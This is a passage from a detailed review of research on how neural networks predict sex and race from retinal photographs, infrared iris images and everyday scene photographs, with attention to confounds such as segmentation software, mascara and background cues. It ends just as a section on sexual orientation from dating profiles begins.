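In 2020, Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues pointed out in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* that nobody had yet replicated the result. Their network classified 82.9% of images correctly. Korot and colleagues then came closer to the original performance without writing code, by giving 173,819 UK Biobank photographs to a Google service that designs and trains a network automatically. On later photographs from the same collection, the network had an AUC of 0.93 and an accuracy of 86.5%.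 Accuracy fell to 78.6% on 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, where many patients had eye disease.

The study also contains two unplanned degradation tests, the first of which compares eyes with and without a lesion at or near the fovea. In the Moorfields photographs, the network was right for 85.4% of the 144 eyes without such a lesion and 69.4% of the 108 eyes with one, so the error rate roughly doubled. Korot and colleagues infer that the fovea is important for predicting sex. It may be, but this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of losing the fovea, because eyes with foveal disease often have damage elsewhere too and look unlike the mostly healthy eyes in the training data. A comparison with eyes that had equally severe disease away from the fovea would be more informative.

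The second test used 714 UK Biobank photographs that specialists had judged too poor to grade. Korot and colleagues describe the accuracy of 77.0% on these as only a slight reduction, although the error rate rose from 13.5% to 23.0%. The network evidently tolerates some loss of quality, but "ungradable" covers many defects. The specialists rejected a photograph if they could not see the macula, disc and main vessels well enough, or if it was too blurred to rule out lesions the size of a microaneurysm (a tiny bulge in a vessel). A photograph rejected for blur could still show a clear disc.

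Hospital images in general seem to be harder. *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, a 2021 study of routine clinical images, reports an AUC of only 0.80 for sex and concludes that doing better than chance seems to require both the fovea and the disc to be visible. The AUC rose to 0.90 with optical coherence tomography, which uses light to scan the retina in depth, but each prediction used 49 cross-sections rather than one photograph.

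### BagNets: evidence from small patches

Lesions and poor photographs change many things at once. In *Interpretable gender classification from retinal fundus images using BagNets* (2021), Ilanchezian, Kobak and colleagues instead used a network limited by design to small patches of the image, so that they could locate the evidence in an image without damaging it.

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, developed this design from a standard ResNet-50. In an ordinary convolutional network, each layer combines neighbouring positions, so a feature in the last layer can depend on most of the image. Brendel and Bethge replaced many of the 3 × 3 filters with 1 × 1 filters, which use only one position each, so each final feature depends on a square of at most 9, 17 or 33 pixels a side in the three versions of the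 model. On a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the largest square covers about 2% of the area.

A BagNet classifies an image in three steps. It computes 2,048 features for each of many overlapping patches. A linear classifier, the same one for every patch, turns these features into a number for each class, which is the patch's evidence for that class. The network then averages the evidence over all patches and converts the averages into probabilities. With two classes, and *e* as a patch's evidence for "male" minus its evidence for "female", this is

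score = (*e*₁ + *e*₂ + … + *e*ₙ) / *n*

probability of "male" = 1 / (1 + exp(−score))

If four patches have evidence of +2, +1, −0.5 and −0.5, the score is their average, 0.5, which gives a probability of 0.62 for "male". Masking that reduced the first patch's evidence to zero would lower the score by 0.5. Doing the same to the second patch would lower it by 0.25, and to both by 0.75. Masking effects in a BagNet add up like this as long as the masked areas are more than one patch width apart, but this isn't guaranteed in ordinary networks. Brendel and Bethge masked small squares that together covered about a quarter of each photograph, first one at a time and then all at once. The sum of the separate effects predicted the joint effect less well in deeper networks.

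A BagNet's heat map therefore shows the actual calculation behind its answer, whereas Grad-CAM only estimates what matters. The map can also show redundant cues. If a BagNet had learned both bright spots in the earlier example, its map would show evidence at both. These maps can also expose shortcuts. On ImageNet, BagNets often identified the tench, a large fish, from the fingers of the angler holding it.

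On retinal photographs, the BagNet of Ilanchezian and colleagues performed about as well as Inception-v3, the type of network that achieved the AUC of 0.97, although BagNet cannot use any feature larger than a patch. It cannot use the distance between the disc and the fovea, or the course of a long vessel across the retina. Small features are therefore enough for about the same performance. This does not show that Inception-v3 relies on the same features, since it could also use larger structures.

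The most informative patches were at the optic disc, which provided mostly evidence for "male", and at the macula, which provided mostly evidence for "female". This makes a purely global cue, such as overall colour or sharpness, less likely, because it should produce similar evidence all over the retina. But it does not mean that men have a distinctive disc and women a distinctive macula. Nearly every photograph contains one of each, so a network could shift all its disc patches towards "male" and all its macula patches towards "female" by the same fixed amount without changing any patient's average or prediction. An AUC calculated from the patches at each place would measure how much the evidence there differs between men and women.

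Compared with the nine-patch test on X-rays, a BagNet needs only one training run, keeps every image intact and uses much smaller regions. Its main disadvantage is that researchers must train a special network, and the heat map shows only what that network learned, whereas cropping works with any network design. Photographers can also do the cropping by choosing where to centre the image. In *Gender Prediction for a Multiethnic Population via Deep Learning*, Betzler, Yang and colleagues (2021) set out to compare sex prediction on photographs centred on the disc, the macula and the outer retina. These photographs need no mask, though their fields overlap.

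Later research partly agrees with the BagNet result. *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) trained networks to predict sex from images of eyes with diabetic retinopathy, in which diabetes damages the retinal vessels. Maps from Guided Grad-CAM, a more detailed version of Grad-CAM, mainly highlighted the macula in women's eyes and the disc and outer vessels in men's eyes. The agreement is notable because the method and the patients differ. However, the researchers looked for this pattern in correctly classified eyes, where the predicted and actual sex are always the same. Misclassified eyes could show whether the maps depend on the predicted sex or the actual sex.

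Researchers have also used BagNets for diagnosis, where they can check the models more thoroughly. *An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* (2025) uses one to detect early diabetic retinopathy and compares its heat maps with lesions that experts had outlined pixel by pixel. No such outlines exist for sex, because no expert knows which features of the retina to mark.

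### Measuring the differences directly

Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence as a gateway to scientific discovery*, tried to identify the specific features, not just the regions, that a network uses to predict sex. They used heat maps and similar tools only for ideas about what those features might be. First they trained a network to predict sex from 4,746 photographs of healthy eyes and listed every feature it might be using. Then they measured these features in 100 new photographs, kept the ones that differed between men and women, and tested those again in another 400.

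Five differences survived. The area around the disc was darker in men, and men's vessels had more branches, more branching points and a greater total length. They also covered more of the upper outer part of the retina. The differences in averages were small, between 0.19 and 0.30 standard deviations. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the X-ray results, even the largest would give an AUC of only 0.58. If all five were independent, the combined separation would be

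√(0.243² + 0.272² + 0.299² + 0.206² + 0.194²) = 0.55

which corresponds to an AUC of 0.65. The real figure is probably lower, since three of the five describe the same network of vessels. These features therefore leave most of the performance of 0.93 to 0.97 unexplained.

Yamashita and colleagues had done better by measuring about 40 features in the eyes of 112 healthy volunteers, including the colour around the disc and the angles of the vessels. Korot and colleagues report that result as an AUC of 0.78, while Delavari and colleagues report it as an accuracy of 77.9%. With so many features and so few eyes, some features will differ between groups by chance, and Delavari and colleagues criticise the earlier study for not correcting for this. They deal with the problem in their own study by testing the shortlisted features on new images. Their design cannot find features that nobody thought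 to measure, and the gap between 0.65 and 0.97 suggests that such features exist.

### Background colour and ethnicity

Race has a more obvious candidate cue, because melanin darkens the background of the retina as well as the skin. *Machine learning derived retinal pigment score from ophthalmic imaging* (Rajesh, Olvera-Barrios and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to measure this colour. The software rejects poor photographs and excludes the vessels and the optic disc. It describes the average colour of the remaining tissue with three numbers, which are lightness, a position between green and red, and a position between blue and yellow. It discards lightness, which depends heavily on the flash and the exposure. It then combines the other two numbers into one, along the direction in which the photographs vary most, which accounts for 90% of the variation in colour. The result is the *retinal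 pigment score*, and a higher score means more pigment.

The team calculated the score for 44,320 people in UK Biobank. To check that it reflects pigment, they searched for genetic variants associated with it in participants of European ancestry. They found variants at 20 places in the genome, 17 of which earlier studies had linked to the colour of hair, skin or eyes.

Scores differed strongly between ethnic groups but also overlapped. Every group had members in every fifth of the range, except that no Chinese participants were in the fifth with the least pigment. Rajesh and colleagues conclude that it is impossible to determine ethnicity from the score alone. This is true of an individual with a middling score, but a classifier can reach a high AUC despite considerable overlap. With averages *m*₁ and *m*₂ and unequal standard deviations *σ*₁ and *σ*₂, the earlier bell-curve formula becomes

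AUC = Φ( (*m*₁ − *m*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²) )

Rajesh and colleagues also applied the score to collections from Tanzania, Australia (Indigenous patients only) and China. They give the median and the middle half of the scores for each, from which one can estimate an average and a standard deviation. The last column uses these estimates to calculate how well the score alone would separate each collection from UK Biobank, where 92% of participants were White:

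| Collection | Median score | Middle half of scores | Estimated AUC against UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | −0.8 | −9.9 to 10.4 | – |
| Indigenous Australian | 27.9 | 18.7 to 35.2 | 0.93 |
| Chinese | 29.8 | 21.9 to 35.4 | 0.96 |
| Tanzanian | 40.2 | 36.4 to 44.9 | 0.99 |

The cameras also differed between collections, so these figures may be too high. Within UK Biobank, which used one type of camera, Black participants scored 1.15 standard deviations higher than White ones, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.79. That figure is probably too low, because the team had already adjusted for skin and hair colour, which removed much of the difference in pigment. Some of the overlap between the groups also comes from measurement error, since the scores of a person's two eyes typically differed by about 8 points, more than half the standard deviation of the whole population.

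Colour can therefore be a strong cue for race without being a marker of it. Its strength depends on which groups a study includes. The networks in Poplin and colleagues' study had to distinguish several groups, some with similar pigmentation, and predicted ethnicity only moderately well. Kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.60 in UK Biobank and 0.75 in EyePACS.

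The same pigment score did not differ between men and women, which suggests that background colour is not a useful cue for sex. This is compatible with the darker area around the disc that Delavari and colleagues found in men. The score averages over the whole background and ignores lightness, so it could easily miss a slight local darkening.

### From colour photographs to vessel skeletons

If pigment were the only cue, removing the colour should make race unpredictable. Researchers had made a similar assumption about their software for diagnosing retinopathy of prematurity, a disease of the retinal vessels in babies born early, because it works from vessel maps that supposedly contain no trace of pigmentation. Coyner, Singh and colleagues tested the assumption in *Association of Biomarker-Based Artificial Intelligence with Risk of Racial Bias* (2023). Their preprint, *Not Color Blind* (2021),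 gives the scores for each stage.

The dataset contained 4,095 photographs of 94 Black and 151 White infants, as identified by their parents. Experts had judged all the infants' vessels normal. A U-Net, a network that labels every pixel of an image, estimated the probability that each pixel belonged to a main artery or vein. The vessel map stores this probability as a grey level from 0 (no chance) to 255 (certainty).

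The team then removed information from the maps in stages. *Thresholding* sets every pixel below a chosen grey level to black. *Binarising* turns all remaining pixels white, which removes differences in brightness. *Skeletonising* thins every white line to a width of one pixel, which removes differences in vessel width. For every version, the team trained a new ResNet-18, so the scores measure what is left in the images. These are the results without a threshold, on 1,350 photographs of 70 other infants:

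| Image | AUC-PR per photograph | AUC per photograph | AUC per infant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour photograph | 0.999 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Grey vessel map | 0.938 | 0.959 | 0.995 |
| Binary map | 0.960 | 0.974 | 0.999 |
| Skeleton | 0.882 | 0.944 | 0.990 |

The study's main measure is AUC-PR, the area under the precision-recall curve. Its chance level is the share of photographs that show Black infants, which is 0.39 here rather than 0.5. The infant-level score uses the median prediction across each infant's photographs. With 27 Black and 43 White infants in the test, an AUC of 0.995 means that about 6 of the 1,161 pairs of one Black and one White infant were in the wrong order. A second researcher repeated two stages with different training settings and different groups of infants and obtained similar scores.

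The near-perfect score for colour photographs is unsurprising, because White infants' photographs contained more red and Black infants' more blue, and the team had excluded groups with intermediate pigmentation. But vessel skeletons, which contain no information about colour, brightness or vessel width, still gave an AUC of 0.94 per photograph.

Raising the threshold leaves only the pixels that the U-Net was more confident about. The AUC per photograph then falls steadily:

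| Minimum grey level | Minimum vessel probability | Grey map | Binary map | Skeleton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20% | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| 100 | 39% | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.84 |
| 150 | 59% | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| 200 | 78% | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| 220 | 86% | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| 240 | 94% | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| 250 | 98% | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| 256 | none left | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The final row is a useful control. All these images are completely black, and the AUC is 0.50, as it should be.

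The vessels are already difficult to see at a threshold of 200, yet combining an infant's photographs raised the AUC for skeletons from 0.80 to 0.94. By the bell-curve calculation, this gain is equivalent to combining about 3.7 independent images, compared with fewer than two for the CT slices. The camera took five views of each eye, so the photographs probably provide more independent evidence than neighbouring chest slices do.

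### Vessel anatomy or segmentation software

The remaining signal could come from real anatomy, if the vessels of Black and White infants branch or curve differently. It could also come from the U-Net, if it traces vessels differently on a dark background. Coyner and colleagues favour the second explanation. About 93% of the infants in the U-Net's training data were White, and the U-Net marked more pixels as vessel in White infants' eyes.

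One experiment kept only grey levels of 10 or less, which correspond to a vessel probability below 4%. These images look black to the human eye, but after binarising they gave an AUC of 0.970 per photograph, almost the same as the full binary map's 0.974. Pixels to which the U-Net assigned almost no probability of being part of a main vessel were therefore enough to predict race. Many of these pixels lie away from the main vessels and may reflect the background or the smaller vessels behind the retina. Others probably surround the main vessels, so the removed vessels may still be visible as gaps, much as a lung mask preserves the outline of the lungs.

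This would also explain why the binary map scored higher than the grey map. Binarising cannot add information about race, but it turns a nearly invisible grey level of 1 into pure white, making faint traces easier for a new network to learn.

Skeletons made at a threshold of 200 contain only confidently detected vessels, so faint pixels cannot explain the results from them. Anatomy is one possible explanation. Coyner and colleagues cite a study of healthy Chinese, Malay and Indian adults with similarly pigmented eyes, which found that vessel width, branching and curvature differed between the groups. But the software could also affect confident detections. If a dark background lowers the contrast at the far end of a vessel, the U-Net will stop detecting the vessel earlier, and the skeleton will be shorter. The team found that after thresholding, the skeletons were still somewhat longer in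 total for White infants. Contrast may also mislead people. Another study the team cites found wider vessels in children of East Asian descent than in White children and attributed the difference to contrast.

One objection to the software explanation is that the U-Net was trained only on grey images with evened-out contrast. Coyner and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, they cannot fully explain their results. The objection is not decisive, because a grey image still shows whether a thin vessel stands out from its background.

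A network could also infer race from differences between hospitals. The infants came from several American hospitals, which may have differed both in their share of Black patients and in how staff took the photographs. The preprint reports checks for birth weight, age and disease, but no comparison within one hospital.

The simplest way to test whether the race signal comes from the software or from anatomy would be to change the colour of a photograph and leave the vessels alone. Researchers could darken the background of a White infant's photograph, run the U-Net again and measure whether the race score of the new vessel map moves towards "Black". If it does, pigment affects the map through the software. A second test could use the retinal pigment score, without altering any images. If the software passes on information about pigment, infants with darker retinas should get higher scores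 for "Black" from their vessel maps than infants of the same race with lighter retinas. There is no obvious reason to expect this difference if the signal is purely anatomical.

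## Sex from infrared images of the eye: iris or mascara

A classifier that infers sex from images of the iris, the coloured ring around the pupil, might rely on anatomy or on errors in the software that isolates the iris. Research on retinal vessel maps faced the same difficulty, but in the iris work researchers found a cue, mascara, that they could see, label and remove.

Iris recognition systems identify people by the texture of the iris. Their cameras use near-infrared light, which penetrates deeper into the iris than visible light and reveals texture even in dark eyes. Software finds the borders of the iris and unwraps it into a rectangle, so that it can compare eyes whose pupils differ in size. It also draws an *occlusion mask*, which marks where eyelids or lashes hide the iris.

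Commercial iris-recognition systems usually store no picture of the face. Tapia, Perez and Bowyer (2016) point out in *Gender Classification From the Same Iris Code* that the iris is then the only source of information about a person's sex. Knowing the sex would shorten a search because the system could skip half of the stored irises.

### Early claims

Kuehlkamp, Becker and Bowyer (2017), in *Gender-From-Iris or Gender-From-Mascara?*, list the accuracies that earlier studies reported:

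| Year | Images | Different people in training and test sets | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 57,137 | No | 75% |
| 2011 | 600 | Yes | 48–62% |
| 2012 | 300 | No | 83% |
| 2014 | 3,000 | No | 97% |
| 2015 | 1,600 | Yes | 50–90% |
| 2016 | 3,000 | Yes | 85% |

The 2012 collection had 100 men and 50 women, so always answering "man" would have been right for two thirds of them, compared with half if men and women were equally common. The 97% comes from an earlier study by Tapia's team. *Analyzing Covariate Influence on Gender and Race Prediction from Near-Infrared Ocular Images* (Bobeldyk and Ross, 2018) reports 91% for the same study with both eyes combined, and 85% to 87% for single eyes.

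High scores mostly come from studies whose training and test sets share people. The main exception is the 2015 study *Exploring gender prediction from iris biometrics*, but it added geometric measurements to the iris texture and used a single test set of only about 56 people.

### The same people in training and test

Having the same people in the training and test sets is a particular problem with iris images, because iris texture identifies a person so well. If the same eye appears in both sets, a classifier can recognise it and repeat the label from training without having learned anything about how the irises of men and women differ.

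The 2014 collection supposedly showed 1,500 people. Bobeldyk and Ross found that it contained far fewer, and the team behind it confirmed the error. With about six images per person and a random split that used 80% of the images for training, the chance that the other five images of a person in the test set were also all in the test set is roughly 0.2⁵, or 0.03%, so almost every test image showed someone who also appeared in the training set. Tapia and colleagues then built a corrected collection, Gender From Iris (GFI), with one image of each eye from 750 men and 750 women.

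Kuehlkamp and colleagues ran the same experiment on both versions. A simple neural network averaged 77% on the version with repeated people and 61% on the corrected one. Suppose the network recognised a share *r* of the test eyes and scored 61% on the rest. Then

0.77 = *r* + 0.61 × (1 − *r*)

which gives *r* = 0.41. Recognising two eyes in five would explain the whole gap. The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the two versions contain different images and different numbers of people.

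Each of these figures is an average over ten random splits, whereas most earlier studies reported only one. Kuehlkamp and colleagues write that results from single splits ranged from 40% to 100%, which is surprisingly wide given the reported spread of about 3 points around each average.

### Iris alone, eye without iris, whole eye

Bobeldyk and Ross (2016), in *Iris or Periocular?*, asked whether the cue to a person's sex was in the iris or in the *periocular* region (the lids, lashes and skin around the eye). The data came from 580 men and 503 women, according to Bobeldyk (2019), in *Attribute Prediction from Near Infrared Iris and Ocular Images*. The crops included the iris alone, the eye region with the iris blanked out, and the whole eye region. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer (2018), in *Predicting Gender from Iris Texture May Be Harder Than It Seems*, report that accuracy was lowest for the unwrapped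 iris, at 65%, and highest for the whole eye region, at 84%. Bobeldyk and Ross later reported the highest accuracy as 85.7%.

Their 2018 study repeated the comparison with newer images from three cameras. For each pixel, the software recorded whether each of eight small filters gave a positive response. It then counted the resulting patterns in tiles of 20 × 20 pixels, and a new classifier learned from the counts for each crop:

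| Crop | Left eye | Right eye |
|---|---|---|
| Iris only | 78.9% | 79.2% |
| Eye region without iris | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Whole eye region | 85.9% | 85.2% |

The classifier doesn't need the iris, since it predicts sex more accurately from images with the iris blanked out than from the iris alone. The size and position of the blanked disc probably provided little information about sex, because Bobeldyk and Ross had centred and rescaled the images.

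It is more doubtful that the iris alone is enough to reach 79%. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer object that the "iris-only" crop also contains the pupil, some white of the eye, and parts of the lids and lashes. The much lower 65% for the unwrapped iris supports their objection, as does the overlap between the evidence in the two crops. If the iris crop and its surroundings provided independent evidence, combining them would have given about 89% for the left eye, not 86%, under the bell-curve assumption used for the X-rays.

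For race, unlike sex, accuracy was higher from the iris crop. The same method separated people the study classed as Caucasian from those it classed as non-Caucasian with 89% accuracy from the iris crop and 83% from the left eye without the iris. The method can therefore extract information from the iris crop, so its weaker result for sex is not simply due to an inability to detect fine texture.

### Makeup as a candidate

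Eye makeup visibly distinguishes many of the women's images from the men's. Kuehlkamp and colleagues went through the GFI images and found mascara or eyeliner in just over 60% of the women's and none of the men's.

Mascara can affect even an unwrapped iris, in two ways. If the software misses some lashes, they stay in the picture as dark streaks, and mascara makes them darker. If it detects them, the occlusion mask grows, and the size and shape of the mask become a cue. The team tested several of these possibilities separately:

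| What the classifier could use | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Average brightness, men against women with makeup | over 60% |
| Average brightness, men against women without makeup | about 50% |
| Occlusion mask only | about 60% |
| Unwrapped iris, pixel values | about 60% |
| Unwrapped iris, counts of local texture patterns | 66% |
| Whole eye region | about 80% |

The occlusion mask contains no iris texture, yet it gave about the same accuracy as the iris pixels. The lung-mask experiments on X-rays lacked this control. Shrinking the unwrapped iris to as little as 2 × 30 pixels also made little difference to accuracy, although hardly any texture survives at that size.

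The team then trained new networks on men and either only the women who wore makeup or only those who wore none. With the women who wore makeup, accuracy rose to 64% for the unwrapped iris and 88% for the whole eye region. With the women who wore none, accuracy fell slightly below the result with all the women included, because the network recognised women without makeup better but men worse.

Labeling everyone with visible makeup a woman and everyone else a man would be right for all the men and 60% of the women, or 80% overall. The networks also scored 80% on the whole eye region. But makeup cannot be the only cue there, because the classifier that Bobeldyk and Ross had trained on images from West Virginia scored 84% on the GFI images, above the 80% possible from visible makeup alone.

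### Training without makeup

For the follow-up, Kuehlkamp and Bowyer put together a larger collection of 6,240 images from 2,005 people, again with makeup labels. They used VGGNet, a convolutional network already trained on ImageNet photographs, in two ways. In one, a linear classifier learned to predict sex from the network's features. In the other, they trained the network's final layers further. These are the average accuracies over 30 splits, with different people in training and test:

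| Women in the training images | Iris, linear classifier | Iris, retrained layers | Eye region, linear classifier | Eye region, retrained layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With and without makeup | 61.6% | 63.4% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| With makeup only | 62.5% | 61.6% | 79.2% | 77.5% |
| Without makeup only | 57.1% | 56.3% | 72.8% | 69.0% |

Excluding the women without makeup lowered accuracy only slightly, while excluding those with makeup lowered it by 4 to 12 points. The smaller pool of women is therefore unlikely to explain the larger drop.

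The bottom row does not give the accuracy for people without makeup, since every test set included women with and without it. A network trained on images without mascara may handle it badly, which may account for part of the drop. The mixed test sets probably also explain why the 88% from the earlier study was not reproduced. That figure may come from a test that excluded women without makeup, who are the hardest to classify.

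Kuehlkamp and Bowyer also gave a classifier 18 simple numbers, such as the position and size of the iris, its average brightness and the sharpness of the picture. It reached 61% accuracy, about the same as VGGNet's 4,096 features of the unwrapped iris. If those features had captured a real difference in texture, they should have done better.

### Removing the last of the lashes

The unwrapped irises still contained bits of eyelid and eyelash that the software had missed. To remove them, Kuehlkamp and Bowyer calculated how often each position was free of lids and lashes across the whole collection. They then masked every position where that frequency fell below a chosen limit and trained new networks. Every image got the same mask, so the networks could not infer sex from its outline.

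Accuracy was 64.2% without a mask, 56.8% with an intermediate mask, and 53.4% with only the positions that were free at least 99% of the time. A smaller picture contains less information of any kind, so the researchers also compared an iris region with a region of similar area mostly outside the iris. The second region gave better results. The saliency-mask test on chest X-rays did not compare regions of similar area.

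The remaining 3.4 points above chance are hard to interpret. The spread between splits was about 2 points, and the test images still included women with makeup. But a network built for everyday photographs may be poor at extracting iris texture, so 53.4% is not an upper limit on how accurately sex can be predicted from the iris.

### Why this case came nearer to an explanation

In the X-ray experiments, no crop or filter singled out a cue. In the infrared eye images, the crops directed attention to the area around the iris, where people could identify mascara as a difference between men and women. Because mascara can be removed, researchers can photograph the same eye with and without it, which tests a named cue more cleanly than even a simulated change in how an X-ray was taken.

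Kuehlkamp and Bowyer's collection contains 143 women photographed both with and without makeup, but they used these pairs only as another training set. A more direct test would give both pictures of each woman to a trained classifier and count how often its answer changes from "woman" with makeup to "man" without it. If the answer rarely changed, the classifier would rely on makeup less than the retraining results suggest.

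Some indirect evidence suggests that makeup affects a classifier's predictions. Bobeldyk and Ross trained a race classifier on men and found that its accuracy fell from about 93% on other men to 79% on women. A classifier trained on women did as well on men as on women. They suggest makeup as a possible reason, though they did not label the images for makeup.

### What makeup leaves unexplained

The shape of the lids, the natural lashes or the skin might explain the 69% to 73% accuracy on the eye region after training without makeup. Eyebrows may also matter in wider pictures. Kuehlkamp and Bowyer describe a study of eye regions cropped from infrared photographs of the face, with accuracies of 86% to 97%. Accuracy fell to 80–84% without the eyebrows, and the eyebrows alone gave 80–95%. Plucking the eyebrows would be grooming, as makeup is, but a label for mascara and eyeliner would miss it.

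Whatever the other cues are, they are probably coarse. Bobeldyk and Ross blurred only the test images and compared the losses for sex and race:

| Width of the blur (standard deviation in pixels) | Sex | Race |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.9% | 89.8% |
| 4 | 78.6% | 64.8% |
| 10 | 70.8% | 57.2% |

Bobeldyk and Ross conclude that the cues for race are much finer than those for sex. Their later paper, *Predicting Soft Biometric Attributes from 30 Pixels*, casts doubt on the conclusion about race because it found cues for both in drastically shrunken images. Bobeldyk reports that networks trained on images of 5 × 6 pixels did about as well as those trained on 340 × 400. The blurred images contained far more detail than that, so the race classifier must have failed to use what was left. For sex, both experiments suggest a coarse cue, which fits dark lashes or the shape of the lids better than iris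 texture.

The iris may also contain an anatomical cue to sex. Bobeldyk and Ross cite a finding that men have more Fuchs' crypts, small pits in the surface of the iris. Neither group tested whether its classifiers respond to them.

### Later claims for the iris

When the training and test sets contained different people, the iris alone gave 56% to 58% accuracy in the follow-up's tests that trained on images without makeup, and 53% after the strictest masking. On this evidence, the iris reveals sex barely better than chance. But Bobeldyk notes that in 2019 Tapia and colleagues claimed 93% and 95% for the two eyes from the unwrapped iris alone, which directly contradicts his own group's findings and those of Kuehlkamp and Bowyer.

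*Gender Classification from Iris Texture Images* (2019) cites an older argument that the gender information comes from the iris itself. In the iris-code study, the useful information was spread across the iris rather than confined to particular concentric bands. Anatomical texture would be expected to produce this pattern, but so would lashes, which can hang across several bands at once.

Visible makeup alone allows only about 80% accuracy on a collection like GFI, so it could not produce 93% or 95% there. The iris may contain texture that VGGNet did not detect, or the 2019 result may depend on its images or on how the team divided them. Running the 2019 method on Kuehlkamp and Bowyer's 30 splits, with their strictest mask, would be a fair test. *A Study of Gender Classification Techniques Based on Iris Images* (2025) still recommends the iris for this purpose as a stable and easily visible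 trait, but it surveys existing methods and does not include that test.

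## Gender and sexual orientation from ordinary photographs

Unlike medical and infrared images, ordinary photographs have no standard frame. They also contain clothes, objects and places, and people who post pictures of themselves choose the lighting, angle and expression. A classifier can therefore predict a demographic attribute from many cues unrelated to anatomy.

### Perceived gender in everyday scenes

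In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured how many such cues there are in two widely used photograph collections, COCO (Common Objects in Context) and OpenImages. Both are used mainly to train programs that recognise objects. Most of their pictures show whole scenes, whereas the Bubbles experiments used faces.

The gender labels for COCO and OpenImages record perceived binary gender, not how the people pictured describe themselves. The team derived the COCO labels from captions that other people had written, while OpenImages annotators judged each person by appearance. "Male" accounts for 69% of the COCO labels and 63% of the OpenImages labels.

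Labels of perceived gender can themselves create a link between gender and background. Someone captioning a photograph of a tiny, helmeted figure on a ski slope may write "man" because of the slope. If this happens often, the slope predicts the label even if it doesn't predict the skier's gender.

The team altered the images in various ways and, for each version, trained and tested a new ResNet-50. They gave simpler classifiers some cues as plain numbers, such as the average colour or a list of the objects present. These are the AUCs for COCO:

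| What the classifier received | AUC |
|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 0.934 |
| Person on a black background | 0.927 |
| Background, with the person's exact shape blacked out | 0.796 |
| Background, with a black box over the person | 0.708 |
| White silhouette of the person on black | 0.748 |
| White box on black | 0.580 |
| Positions of 17 points on the body | 0.648 |
| The same points, centred and scaled to one size | 0.580 |
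| Centre of the box only | 0.515 |
| List of which of 80 kinds of object are present | 0.754 |
| Photograph at 28 × 28 pixels, in colour | 0.619 |
| Photograph at 28 × 28 pixels, in grey | 0.519 |
| Photograph at 7 × 7 pixels, in colour | 0.592 |
| Average red, green and blue | 0.580 |

Results on OpenImages were similar, with 0.63 when a box covered the person, 0.64 at 7 × 7 pixels and 0.59 from the average colour.

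### What remains when the person is covered

A mask over the person still reveals the person's size and shape, just as a lung mask reveals the shape of the lungs. Meister and colleagues also tested the masks by themselves, so it is possible to estimate what the surroundings add. Under the bell-curve assumption used for the X-rays, the AUC of 0.708 for the background with a box corresponds to a separation of 0.774 standard deviations, and the 0.580 for the box alone to 0.286. If the two kinds of evidence are independent, the background itself contributes

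√(0.774² − 0.286²) = 0.72

which is an AUC of 0.69. The same calculation for the silhouette-shaped mask also gives 0.69. So the surroundings probably carry about the same information in both tests, and the higher score with the silhouette comes from the person's outline.

The objects people appear with are part of this information. Skateboards, ties and snowboards were among the best predictors of "male", and hair dryers, handbags and teddy bears among the best predictors of "female". The cues are highly redundant. A classifier given only 30 randomly chosen kinds of object still reached 0.668, and one given 10 reached 0.580. A classifier given the full list of objects did better than one given the background with a box over the person, perhaps because the box hides things people wear or carry.

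Meister and colleagues suggest that average colour differs by gender because many photographs of men show grassy sports fields, while many of women are close-ups of people with fairly light skin. They also conclude that shapes no longer help at 28 × 28 pixels, because performance on grey images of that size was almost at chance. This may understate how much useful information about shape remains. The white box shows only the person's size and position, yet it gave 0.580, and a person's size is still visible in many 28-pixel photographs. A network would have to find the person before it could use their size. Finding the body is easier in chest X-rays, which still reveal race at about this size, because the chest is always in roughly the same place.

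Models can predict gender better than chance when no person is visible, which shows that photographs of men and women in these collections differ in setting, framing and activity. In COCO, people labelled female fill 18% of the picture on average, compared with 13% for people labelled male. Men more often appear small and in action, while women more often appear large and standing still. These differences could arise from how people live, what photographers choose to shoot or post, or how the dataset creators searched for images. The experiments cannot separate these causes, and Meister and colleagues make no causal claims.

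The differences carry over from one collection to another. A network trained on COCO backgrounds with the person boxed out scored 0.607 on OpenImages, and one trained on OpenImages scored 0.579 on COCO. But both collections came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, so this is a limited test of whether the differences hold beyond that site's users.

The results also don't show how much a network trained on whole photographs relies on the background. Adding the background to the person raises the AUC only from 0.927 to 0.934, but a small gain is expected even if the network uses the background well. If the background (AUC 0.69 alone) and the person (0.927) were fully independent cues, combining them would give only 0.938. Some individual images suggest that the person is the main cue. With the person visible, the network was confident about women playing tennis, a setting it otherwise associated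 with men.

Meister and colleagues conclude that removing gender from such images is largely infeasible, because the cues are everywhere and many of them matter for recognising objects. Their experiments support this well. They also conclude that the output of a gender classifier is nearly incoherent, since it might really mean "the person most likely to be holding an umbrella". That is a fair description of a classifier that receives only backgrounds or object lists, but it fits one that receives whole photographs less well, because the person's appearance is enough for almost the full score.

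They also examined a program trained to delete the pixels that reveal gender, and found that 76.8% of the deleted pixels were in the background. They take this to mean that the program removes more information from the scene than from the person. But the background makes up most of the picture, and the program deleted about 20% of the background. If people fill 15% of a typical image, it must have deleted about 35% of their pixels, so it concentrated on people.

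### Sexual orientation from dating profiles

Researchers can cover the person in a COCO image and keep the scene, but covering the glasses, make-up or beard in a close-up of a face also hides the anatomy underneath.

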